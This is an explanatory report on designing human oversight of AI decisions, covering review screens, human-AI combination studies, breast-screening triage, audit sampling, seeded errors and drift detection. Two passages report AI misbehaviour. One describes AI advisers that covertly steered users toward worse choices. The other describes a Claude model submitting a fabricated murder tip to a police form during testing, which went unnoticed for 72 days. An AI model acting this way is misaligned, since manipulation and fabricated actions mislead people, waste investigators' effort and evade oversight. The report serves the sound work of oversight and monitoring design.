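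For most claims, arguing both sides would be a mistake. If the policy expired in March and the treatment was in June, a well-written case for paying can only waste the reviewer's time or lead them to override a correct denial.

### A source outside the system

All the remedies so far leave the clerk with material that the model selected or wrote. If the model overlooked a second letter, the clerk won't learn about it from the model's confidence or its arguments for both sides. The clerk needs at least one source that didn't pass through the model, such as the original documents, the hospital's own record or a phone call to the patient.

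People are bad at noticing when advice is biased. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about purchases and personal problems. Some advisers secretly aimed to promote a worse option and raised the odds that people preferred it roughly five- to eightfold, yet between 76% and 87% of the people who used these advisers called them helpful. An insurer that asks its clerks whether they find the recommendations useful will therefore learn little about the soundness of those recommendations.

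A second AI isn't automatically an independent source. Illingworth (2026), in *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes*, reports on a study by researchers from Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute in which 416 people judged an AI's answers, some of them with an AI assistant. The assistance cut the share of the AI's mistakes that people caught from 36.7% to 20.6%. The hospital's price list doesn't sway a clerk in this way, and its errors have different causes from the model's, but the insurer has to obtain the list and keep it up to date.

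### The reviewer's job

Even a well-designed screen depends on a reviewer who wants to use it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops with specialists in psychology and computer science. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches that gave them something to look for, such as borderline grades or points the AI tended to award too easily.

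When the participants designed their own screens on paper, they wanted a clear description of their responsibilities, insight into how the AI reached its decisions, a meaningful part in the work, and contact with other reviewers and the AI. Faas and colleagues turned these wishes into twelve design considerations, but they didn't test in the workshops whether screens that follow them help people catch more errors.

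*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* put some of these ideas into practice in 2026. Eight university tutors oversaw an AI learning assistant that 159 statistics students used. Alongside teaching and grading, each tutor reviewed at least five conversations a week and wrote feedback on the assistant's behaviour. The tutors found the work repetitive, missed contact with the students and with each other, and couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything.

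The researchers then made six changes to the screen for the last weeks of the course. A filter let tutors choose which conversations to concentrate on, which made the work more stimulating. A feature for sharing cases with other tutors gave them a sense of community, and they wanted to extend it to students. But the tutors still doubted that their feedback mattered. Their doubt was reasonable, because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback first and the team used it to update the model only once, so the screen had little effect to show.

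The study had eight participants and no comparison group, so it can't show how large any of these effects are. It also measured the tutors' experience, not the errors they caught. Still, it suggests a few simple steps the insurer could take: let clerks choose between types of claim, give them a way to discuss odd cases, and tell them what happened after a correction. Clerks who can choose may, however, pick the easy claims and leave the dull ones with the most errors.

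### Time pressure and repeated use

People finish less work when they review carefully. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used the same agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task down and checked the agent's output closely, and completed less as a result.

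Most of the remedies are supported only by short experiments in which participants had no backlog of cases. Buçinca and colleagues, Kim and colleagues, and Vasconcelos and colleagues all tested people online on low-stakes tasks. The veterinary radiologists were professionals, but the study didn't follow them through months of ordinary work. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) did vary how much time people had to solve logic puzzles. Time pressure changed which kinds of AI help worked best, so the design that performs best in an unhurried test may not be the best one for a busy office.

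Forced reflection is probably the most fragile of these methods. A clerk with 80 claims to finish can type "agree" into a box as automatically as they click a button, and the word "Verify" beside each instruction made no detectable difference in Skitka's flight simulation. Commit-first review can become just as automatic if clerks learn to enter "refuse" every time and wait for the model to correct them. The insurer would notice this in its records because the first answers would no longer vary with the claims. A cropped image or an independent record should hold up better under pressure because it makes checking faster, although nobody in these experiments tested that over months.

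### One refused claim, before and after

For the patient with the knee operation, the insurer's current screen shows the clerk "Refuse: condition existed before cover began", a confidence of 94%, and three paragraphs of reasons. The hospital's letter is behind a link. The clerk can confirm the refusal with one click but must write a justification to pay the claim. The letter mentions "occasional knee pain, 2019", which the model's summary gives as "history of knee disease", and the clerk can discover the difference only by opening the link.

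The new screen first shows the clerk the letter and the policy clause side by side, with the date cover began taken from the insurer's records, but no recommendation. The clerk chooses "pay", "refuse" or "can't tell from this file" and explains the choice in a sentence. Then the model's decision appears, with the words "occasional knee pain, 2019" marked in the letter and the best argument for each side in two lines. The clerk can keep or change the first answer, and either final decision takes the same effort. If the clerk can't tell, a colleague phones the surgeon to ask whether the old pain and the new injury are related. If the patient appeals, the clerk later sees the outcome.

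If this takes nine minutes instead of six, the insurer's 590 daily refusals need about 30 more hours of work a day, or nearly four more staff. At the same hourly cost, that adds $2.50 per refusal, or $1,475 a day.

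## What happens to results when people and AI share decisions

Nobody has shown that the insurer's new refusal screen will make more of its refusals correct. Catch rates and override rates each describe only one part of a design. To judge the whole design, the insurer has to count how many final decisions are correct and compare that with how many the clerks or the model would get right alone. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) recommends asking for such evidence whenever somebody mentions a human in the loop, because the phrase reassures people even when the human has no effect.

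### Beating the better part

Researchers call it augmentation when a person with AI does better than the person alone, and synergy when the two together do better than either alone. An organisation that is free to choose how decisions are made should want synergy, because without it either the person or the model would do at least as well alone.

As the review rule implies, a reviewer improves on the model only by correcting more errors than they introduce. With chance of error p, catch rate d and wrongful override rate f, that means:

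p × d > (1 − p) × f

The insurer's upper two risk bands contain 2,000 claims, of which 160 are wrong. Clerks who catch 13.6% of errors would correct about 22 of them. If they also wrongly changed 1% of the 1,840 correct claims, they would add 18 errors, leaving slightly fewer than the model alone. At 2% they would add 37, and the insurer would get more decisions right by skipping the review.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations scored better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard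 deviation, with a correction for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of −0.23 puts the average combination at about the 41st percentile of scores for the better of the two alone.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI did better, the combination did much worse than the AI (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people got the same kind of AI help on different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%, so people's overrides evidently spoiled more of the AI's answers than they fixed. At identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

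Tasks where people chose among fixed options showed losses (g = −0.27). Tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, showed a gain that could be due to chance (g = 0.19), although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the work, too few to tell whether dividing the work gives better results.

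The comparison is somewhat biased against combinations because it picks the better of the person and the AI after the results are in. When the two are about equally good, the combination is compared with whichever had the luckier sample. That could explain a little of the average loss, but hardly a g of −0.54.

Most of those experiments used older AI that could only classify or predict. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with almost no overlap in studies. By October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. Combinations again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The interval for this loss overlaps the earlier one, so this isn't evidence that combinations have become worse. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted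 the results. The researchers checked only about 30 papers at each step, so some entries are probably wrong.

Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a score for the AI alone. Without that score, we can't tell whether the person added anything to the model. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial of medical diagnosis in which GPT-4 alone scored 92% on written cases, doctors with access to it scored 76%, and doctors without it scored 74%. If the trial had compared only the two groups of doctors, GPT-4 would have looked like a tool that barely works.

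As models improve, they will outperform people on more tasks, and on such tasks, people and AI together have tended to do worse than AI alone. But a person who is worse on average may still be better on some cases, or at some part of each case. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations did better, relative both to people alone and to the better of the two alone, when people and AI divided the work. They call the finding exploratory because experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in other ways.

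### A score that sets the number of readers

Breast screening is the best-tested case of an AI score deciding how many people look. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, and most of the images show no cancer. MASAI, a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, tested whether a score could tell which images needed the second reader. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe the procedure:

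1. After a radiographer had taken the images, software assigned each woman at random to AI-supported reading or standard double reading.
2. In the AI group, a program scored the images from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer.
3. One radiologist read images with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score.
4. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious spots. Radiologists had instructions to read the images first and turn on the marks at the end.
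5. For the riskiest 1%, they were to recall the woman for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |

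Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no change in false alarms. The increase in cancers found is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%).

The result in the last row of the table, the trial's main outcome, took two more years. An interval cancer is one that a doctor diagnoses after a normal screening result and before the next screening, so it is often one that the readers missed. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases". The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the difference could easily be due to chance. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, established that the AI group's rate was not much worse. The trial's limit was 20% more interval cancers, and the confidence interval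 ran from 35% fewer to 18% more.

In the trial, sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds, also rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Screening found 338 of the 420 cancers in the AI group, and the other 82 were found afterwards. Most of the rise in sensitivity comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening rather than the 11 fewer found afterwards. The trial assigned women at random, so about equal numbers in each group should have had cancer, but the AI group had 65 more diagnoses. In the other group, some of those cancers will turn up at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. The trial found no increase in the mildest early growths, which is reassuring, but it didn't measure deaths or unnecessary treatment.

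### Triage and a safety net in Germany

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists still read every mammogram. The AI tagged 57% of examinations as normal so that radiologists could go through them faster. If a radiologist judged an examination unsuspicious but the AI rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert showed the location and prompted the radiologist to look again.

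After statistical adjustment, radiologists using the AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. The safety net displayed 2,233 alerts. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one for every 11 alerts displayed. That is a far better ratio than for most of the hospital drug warnings that doctors learn to dismiss.

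PRAIM was not randomized. Radiologists decided for each examination whether to use the AI software, and this seriously biased the comparison. Some used it to read the examinations it had tagged normal, then switched to their old software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their analysis plan to give the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to fall in either group. This correction can only account for differences that researchers know about, so MASAI is stronger evidence that the AI caused the gain. PRAIM included 119 radiologists and equipment from five makers, which makes it better evidence that something similar happens outside a trial.

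### How much of the benefit comes from routing

Routing reduced the number of readings in MASAI because most women had one reader instead of two. It probably doesn't explain the extra cancers detected, since removing a second reader can't by itself reveal a cancer that two readers would have missed. The marks, the visible scores and the instruction to recall the riskiest 1% are more likely causes. Hernström and colleagues wanted radiologists to know the score so that they would expect more cancers among high-risk images and fewer among low-risk ones, which should counteract the tendency to miss rare targets. But the trial tested all these changes together, so its results don't show how much each contributed to the gain.

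In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) ran an AI in the background while radiologists read the mammograms of 10,889 women in Scotland as usual. They then simulated a rule under which the AI replaced the second radiologist whenever it agreed with the first that a woman did not need to come back. One version of this rule would have cut the workload by 37% and found the same cancers as routine reading.

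The extra cancers came from a second measure, which ran live. When the AI flagged a woman whom routine reading had cleared, radiologists looked again. They did this 1,345 times, recalled 55 women and found 11 more cancers. That is about 122 reviews per cancer, though 63% of the reviews took 30 seconds or less. The routing half of the study assumes that radiologists would read just as well if they knew there might be no second reader, which a simulation can't test.

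Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, found much the same in a meta-analysis of 13 studies, most of them simulations. Routing left the detection rate about the same (1.02 times the usual rate, interval 0.98 to 1.07) and cut first readings by 44% to 70%. Showing the AI's marks to readers may raise detection, but only two studies tested this, and their results are compatible with anything from a 10% decrease to a 91% increase.

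Neither MASAI nor PRAIM had a group in which the AI decided alone, so they show an improvement on current practice without testing for synergy. Sossavi and colleagues list a Swedish study of 55,581 women that did include this comparison:

| Who reads | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 4.43 | 1.55% |
| Two radiologists | 4.50 | 2.93% |
| One radiologist and AI | 4.70 | 2.80% |
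| Two radiologists and AI | 4.84 | 3.1% |

One radiologist plus the AI found more cancers than two radiologists or the AI alone. But they found only slightly more than the AI alone, which recalled barely half as many women. Whether adding the radiologist is better than using the AI alone therefore depends on how many extra false alarms are acceptable for each additional cancer found.

### Doctors who count the same evidence twice

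A common alternative to routing is to show the doctor the AI's prediction for every case and let them combine it with other information. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) tested this with professional radiologists reading chest X-rays. The experiment varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's predicted probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The history improved their assessments. The predictions made no difference on average, because confident predictions improved the assessments and uncertain ones made them worse.

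Agarwal and colleagues traced this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgment, and they treated the two as independent evidence even though both drew on the same image.

The second mistake, counting the same evidence twice, is easy to make. Suppose one in five patients with certain symptoms has pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 4. A radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as likely with pneumonia as without it, which raises the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. If the AI's prediction is based on the same shadow, the probability should stay at 50%. A radiologist who treats the prediction as new evidence multiplies the odds by four again and gets 4 to 1, or 80%.

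Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless somebody can correct these mistakes, it is best to give each case either to the AI or to a radiologist, and only rarely to a radiologist with the AI's help. This is learning to defer, but here the person's accuracy changes once they see the prediction. The breast screening studies are a partial counterexample, since their radiologists saw AI output and results improved. One likely reason is that a radiologist can check a mark or an alert against the image, but not a bare probability.

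### Bias in recruiting and risk scores

Many social decisions have no test that eventually shows who was right, as a biopsy can in medicine, so researchers often compare results across groups. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied 27 months of work at Jobindex, a Danish recruitment agency. For each vacancy, recruiters could choose whether to look at a list of AI-recommended candidates before searching the CV database. The search results hid names, photos and gender.

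Kaya and Bogers measured fairness as the chance that a qualified woman is selected divided by the chance that a qualified man is. If recruiters contact 10% of the qualified women and 12.5% of the qualified men, the ratio is 0.8, which American regulators use as a rough warning level. Recruiters working alone produced fairer lists than the AI did. Recruiters who looked at the AI's recommendations first and then searched for themselves produced the fairest lists.

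So on this measure, recruiters and the list together did better than either alone. But recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on the industry or how hard the vacancy seemed, and the vacancies where they used it may have been easier to fill fairly. Jobindex also doesn't know who got the jobs, so the study doesn't show whether fairer lists led to fairer hiring or better matches.

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked people recruited online to predict criminal defendants' behaviour and showed some of them a computer's risk score. Those who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the score itself. They also used the score unevenly, raising their estimates of risk for Black defendants and lowering them for white ones.

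In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) later showed that better predictions needn't lead to better decisions. They had 2,140 people decide on pretrial release or government loans. Seeing risk scores changed how much weight people gave to risk compared with other aims, such as liberty or access to credit. This shift widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9% in the release decisions and cut the aid granted by 8.3% in the loan decisions. The participants were not judges or officials, whose training might protect them. Still, an insurer that shows clerks a fraud score should check whether they become stricter with everyone or only with some claimants.

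### Which settings resemble each other

Whether a design will work elsewhere depends on how common errors are, whether anyone finds out the truth, how much time there is, and what people know that the AI doesn't.

| Setting | Error rate | How the truth comes out | Time for a case | What people may know that the AI doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | Standard reading missed about 26% of cancers | A biopsy, or a later diagnosis | About a minute | Reported symptoms, earlier images |
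| Recruiting | Unknown | Rarely, and late | Varies | What the employer really wants |
| Pretrial release | High, since behaviour is hard to predict | Only for defendants whom the judge releases | Often minutes | What people say in court |
| Small insurance payments | 2% | A clerk reads the letter | Six minutes | What the hospital says on the phone |

Information that people have and the AI lacks matters more than the averages suggest. In MASAI's AI group, 169 of the 1,110 recalls happened because a woman had reported symptoms, which no program can read off an image. In the Scottish study, radiologists' most common reason for dismissing the AI's flags was that the images showed no notable change from earlier ones. There is less reason to expect people to improve on a good score when they have no such information, as with online participants reading a short description of a defendant.

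Routing also requires a score that ranks cases well, and a score may do so only for some groups. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* reports that, among women without earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips, radiologists found 0.6 cancers per 1,000 in the low-risk group and 136 in the top group. The top group made up 3% of examinations and, on these figures, contained about half the cancers found. The same paper reports only 48.5 per 1,000 in the top group among women who had had surgery. Thresholds may also need resetting for new patients. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that this happened when British clinics tried out Google's system, because the new patients' images differed from the earlier ones.

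The insurer's small payments most resemble breast screening, because errors are uncommon and a clerk with the letter can settle most of them. The insurer could copy the Swedish routing and have a second clerk read the 500 claims in its top band. If each clerk catches 70% of the errors they see, the first misses 30 of the 100 errors and the second catches 21 of those, saving $8,400 for $2,500 of work. The second reading would still save more than it costs if the second clerk caught only half as many. In the middle band, a second reading would save $5,040 and cost $7,500.

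Refusals that depend on judgment are more like recruiting decisions. Besides comparing clerks who see the model's recommendation with clerks who don't, the insurer can check whether the recommendation changes refusal rates more for some groups of patients than for others.

### What changes after the first session

Most experiments last an hour or a day, while clerks will use the system for years. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes with repeated use. They define four effects, which these invented figures illustrate. Suppose clerks who have never used the model get 90% of decisions right. They get 94% right on their first day with it, 91% after six months, and 87% if it then breaks down.

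- The immediate effect is the gain on first use: 94 − 90, or 4 points.
- The habituation effect is the change that comes from getting used to the model: 91 − 94, or −3 points.
- The global effect is the sum of those two, 1 point, and is what the insurer gets in the long run.
- The skilling effect is the change in unaided work after long use: 87 − 90, or −3 points.

A one-session experiment measures the immediate effect, which for the insurer would be four times the lasting benefit. Habituation can also help if clerks gradually learn which mistakes to expect from the model.

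Running the experiment for longer doesn't solve the problem if the same clerk handles some claims with the model and some without. After six months, that clerk's unaided work has got worse too, so the comparison is closer to 91 against 87, which again gives a gain of about 4 points when the true gain is 1. Wang and Baiocchi mention a field experiment in which a judge saw risk scores for randomly chosen defendants. A test for effects carrying over from one case to the next found none, but it may have been too weak to detect them.

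MASAI has this weakness too. Its 16 radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read, so the same people read with and without AI. If using the AI had made them worse at reading without it, the trial would exaggerate the AI's benefit. The detection rates show no clear sign of this. In the standard group, the rate was 5.1 per 1,000 among the first 80,000 women and 5.0 in the whole trial. In the AI group, it rose from 6.1 to 6.4, perhaps because the radiologists were learning to use the tool.

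Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring all four effects by randomly dividing people into those who always have the assistance, those who never do, those who start at different times and those who stop at different times. The insurer could give its new refusal screen to a few randomly chosen clerks each month, and later take it away from some of them for a while. The method assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout. If the supplier replaces the model in month four, the insurer can no longer tell whether a change in results comes from the clerks or the new model.

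## Checking samples and changing the level of oversight

Comparing groups of clerks can show how a new screen affects the claims they see. But under the review rule, clerks see only the 2,000 riskiest of the day's 10,000 claims. The other 8,000 contain about 40 errors. If an update to the model raised that number to 240 and the model assigned high confidence to every one, the clerks' queue would be no longer than before and they would record the same number of corrections.

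### Outcomes that nobody sees

Past decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe, which researchers call the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as an example. If a judge detains a defendant until trial, nobody learns whether that defendant would have come back to court. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system then come from the same decision system that the new one is supposed to improve. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, lending, financial auditing and content moderation.

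Statistical corrections exist, but they need strong assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives exact estimates under two assumptions. The first is that, among cases with the same recorded details, whether anybody saw the outcome is unrelated to what the outcome was. The second is that every kind of case had some chance of having its outcome seen. A clerk who picks out claims on a hunch may violate the first assumption, and a threshold violates the second because claims below it have no chance of review. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when the decision-maker had no unrecorded information.

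An insurer can check its decisions more easily than a court can, because an auditor can open a paid claim and read the hospital's letter, while nobody can find out what a detained defendant would have done. If the auditor uses random numbers to choose which claims to open, both assumptions hold automatically.

Complaints can't replace this audit sample, because few patients will complain that the insurer paid their hospital $360 too much. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulators, for similar reasons, advise against estimating how common a drug's side effect is from the reports people happen to send in.

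### A random sample of 200

Suppose the insurer audits 200 of the 8,000 claims each day, at a cost of $1,000. At an error rate of 0.5%, the sample contains one error on average. A single day's result is nearly useless for estimating the error rate, because the sample contains no errors on about 37% of days, and a day with exactly one is compatible with anything from 1 to 220 errors among the 8,000 claims. If auditors find 30 errors in 6,000 claims over 30 days, the range narrows to 27 to 57 errors a day.

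When a sample contains no errors, the insurer can still calculate an upper limit on the error rate. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n random cases are all correct is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If the error rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty samples would be free of errors, so the 95% upper limit is about 3/n. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Drug researchers use it to estimate the highest plausible risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial had.

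A clean sample of 200 therefore shows only that the error rate is below 1.5%. To show that it is below 0.1%, the insurer needs 3,000 clean cases, which takes 15 days and $15,000. A model's true error rate must be well below 0.1% for it to have a good chance of passing this test. An even chance requires a rate of about 0.023%, or one error in 4,300 claims.

Repeating the test until the model passes makes the test much weaker. A model with a true error rate of 0.1% passes a single test only 5% of the time, but an insurer that tested up to 24 batches of 3,000 in a year and accepted the model after the first batch without errors would accept it about 71% of the time. The insurer should decide in advance how many attempts to allow.

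The rule also assumes that auditors notice every error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that anyone who reports zero events should ask how thorough the search was. If auditors catch 70% of errors, the insurer needs about 4,300 clean claims instead of 3,000. Auditors should therefore work from the original documents without seeing the model's output, which makes an audit slower and more expensive than an ordinary review. The limit also holds only for the mix of claims in the sample. If 60 of the sampled claims came from one hospital and were all correct, that hospital's error rate could still be as high as 5%.

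### Sampling where the losses are

In a purely random sample, most reviews go to claims where an error costs little. Suppose an error costs $200 on 7,500 of the claims and $3,400 on the other 500, which keeps the average at $400. With an error rate of 0.5% in both groups, the 500 large claims account for $8,500 of the $16,000 lost each day, but a random sample of 200 would include only 12 or 13 of them.

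The insurer can instead audit 100 claims from each group and weight the results. Each audited small claim represents 75 claims, so an error in one counts as 75 errors, while each audited large claim represents five. Without these weights, the insurer would greatly overestimate its losses.

After 30 days, the standard error of the estimated daily loss is about $2,900, compared with $6,400 for the random sample. About 42 reviews a day chosen this way provide as much information about losses as 200 chosen at random, which saves about $790 a day. The estimated number of errors becomes somewhat less precise because the insurer audits fewer small claims. However the insurer divides its reviews, every claim needs some chance of selection. Otherwise, the insurer will again have no information about errors in the group it leaves out.

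### Planting errors to test the reviewers

The insurer can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by seeding their queues with known ones. For example, it can take an old claim with a verified amount of $1,480, change the model's output to $1,840 and put the claim in a clerk's queue. The payment software must remove every seeded claim before any payment is made.

The middle risk band is worth reviewing only if clerks catch at least 31% of its errors. If they catch 20 of 50 seeded errors, the true rate could be from 28% to 54%, so the insurer can't be sure that review is worthwhile. If they catch 80 of 200, the range is 34% to 47%, so the insurer can conclude that it is, at a cost of $1,000 in clerks' time.

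Airports have used this method on a large scale. In threat image projection, the X-ray machine inserts a picture of a gun or an explosive into the image of a real passenger's bag. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, a screener who spots it learns immediately that it was artificial, and one whose monthly score falls below the standard must take remedial training. An office with few seeded errors per person should be slower to judge individuals, because a clerk who catches 70% of errors on average will catch five or fewer out of ten seeded errors about 15% of the time.

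Seeds may also keep reviewers alert, since people miss more errors when errors are rare. Airports have mainly used projected images to train and monitor staff, and the evidence for a direct benefit is more limited. Four laboratory experiments in the same paper tested whether the benefit of probes extends to targets that don't resemble them and whether it depends on the feedback. A benefit limited to errors that resemble the seeds would be of little use to the insurer, which most needs to find errors it hasn't anticipated.

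Making a clerk more alert doesn't always improve the results. In the signal detection model used earlier, an ideal clerk catches 28% of errors in the middle band, where 60 of 1,500 claims are wrong. If the insurer adds 60 seeded errors a day and the clerk adjusts to the higher share of errors, the catch rate rises to 40%. The clerk then corrects seven or eight more real errors but wrongly changes about 11 more correct claims. Heavy seeding is therefore worthwhile only if a missed error is worse than a wrongful override, or if inattention has pushed the catch rate below the ideal clerk's. A few seeded errors a day are enough for measurement.

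Artificial cases can also be easy to recognize. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had screeners rate projected images, and note that visible artifacts and implausible scenarios could make the method less effective. If clerks learn that seeded claims always have a round amount or an old date, they will catch the seeds and miss real errors, and the measured catch rate will be too high. The best protection is to reuse mistakes the model really made, especially the confident ones that auditors found. The insurer should also have someone re-read a random sample of claims clerks approved. If clerks catch 80% of seeds but the second reading suggests they catch only 40% of real errors, the seeds are too easy.

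### Watching for drift

Drift is a change in the inputs, or in how well a component handles them, after its owner has tested it. Software can track some signs of drift, such as the average payment, the share of claims from each hospital, how often the trigger sends a claim to staff and how often clerks override the model. These signs appear quickly but are ambiguous. A fall in overrides may mean that the model has improved or that the clerks have stopped reading. Seeded errors can show which, because clerks would miss more of them only if they had stopped reading.

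The audit sample measures errors directly but reveals changes slowly. In a normal week it contains about seven errors, and an alarm set at 14 errors a week would go off by chance about once in 18 months. If a hospital chain that sends 5% of the claims redesigned its letters, and the model's error rate on those claims jumped from 0.5% to 10%, the number of errors among the 8,000 claims would rise from 40 to 78 a day. The alarm would take about two weeks on average to go off, by which time the insurer would have lost an extra $213,000.

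Counting errors by chain detects the problem much faster. The sample includes about ten of this chain's claims a day, which normally contain one error every 20 days but contain one a day after the redesign. An alarm set at three errors in a week would go off after about three days, when the extra loss is about $46,000. If the insurer watched 20 chains of this size, it would get a false alarm roughly every nine weeks, which is acceptable.

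### A false police tip, found after 72 days

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page that collects tips about unsolved murders. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, the model submitted a form reporting an invented sighting of someone who matched the description in a case. 102.5 The Bone's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), an ABC News story, reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

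The model's instructions prohibited logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving out personal data and sending anything destructive. They didn't prohibit submitting forms in general, and no person was watching at the time, so only later review could catch the tip. Reviewers found it after 72 days, and the police heard about it nine days after that.

*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that most of the cases Anthropic disclosed came from a transcript review that began in July. The review started with cybersecurity tests, expanded to other runs with possible internet access, and looked for the most severe incidents first. Concentrating on the highest risks was sensible, but a small random sample of the other runs would have given less severe incidents some chance of being found early. That chance can't be calculated because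 Anthropic did not publish how many transcripts it reviewed or how many incidents it found.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of the incidents it covers as minimal. For the tip, this was partly luck, because the police website marked it as spam. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that it never reached investigators. If it had, they could have spent weeks looking for a witness who didn't exist, and a correction in October would not have recovered that time.

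Delay costs more when a fault recurs. If a fault caused the insurer to make ten wrong $400 payments a day, it would cost $288,000 if found after 72 days, compared with $28,000 if found after a week.

Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring software reliably catches such behaviour. Anthropic says the software blocked every case in its report, but that is limited evidence that it will catch new ones. Even if it had blocked all of 30 independent test cases, it could still miss up to 10% of similar cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks an attempt to escape a test environment before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

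### Moving from approval to audit and back

No study has tested a complete procedure for changing the level of oversight. The procedure below combines the review rule, the sampling methods and the cases already described.

Suppose the insurer starts using its model for 1,000 dental bills a day, with the usual $400 loss per error. At first, clerks decide every bill before they see the model's output, and a colleague settles disagreements. This measures the model's error rate on all bills, not only suspicious ones.

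| Change | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| From approval to live monitoring | The 95% upper limit on the error rate is below the break-even rate, both overall and for each large group of bills |
| From live monitoring to audit | Monitors catch seeded errors but find too few real ones to justify their time, and the insurer has shown that it can recover overpayments |

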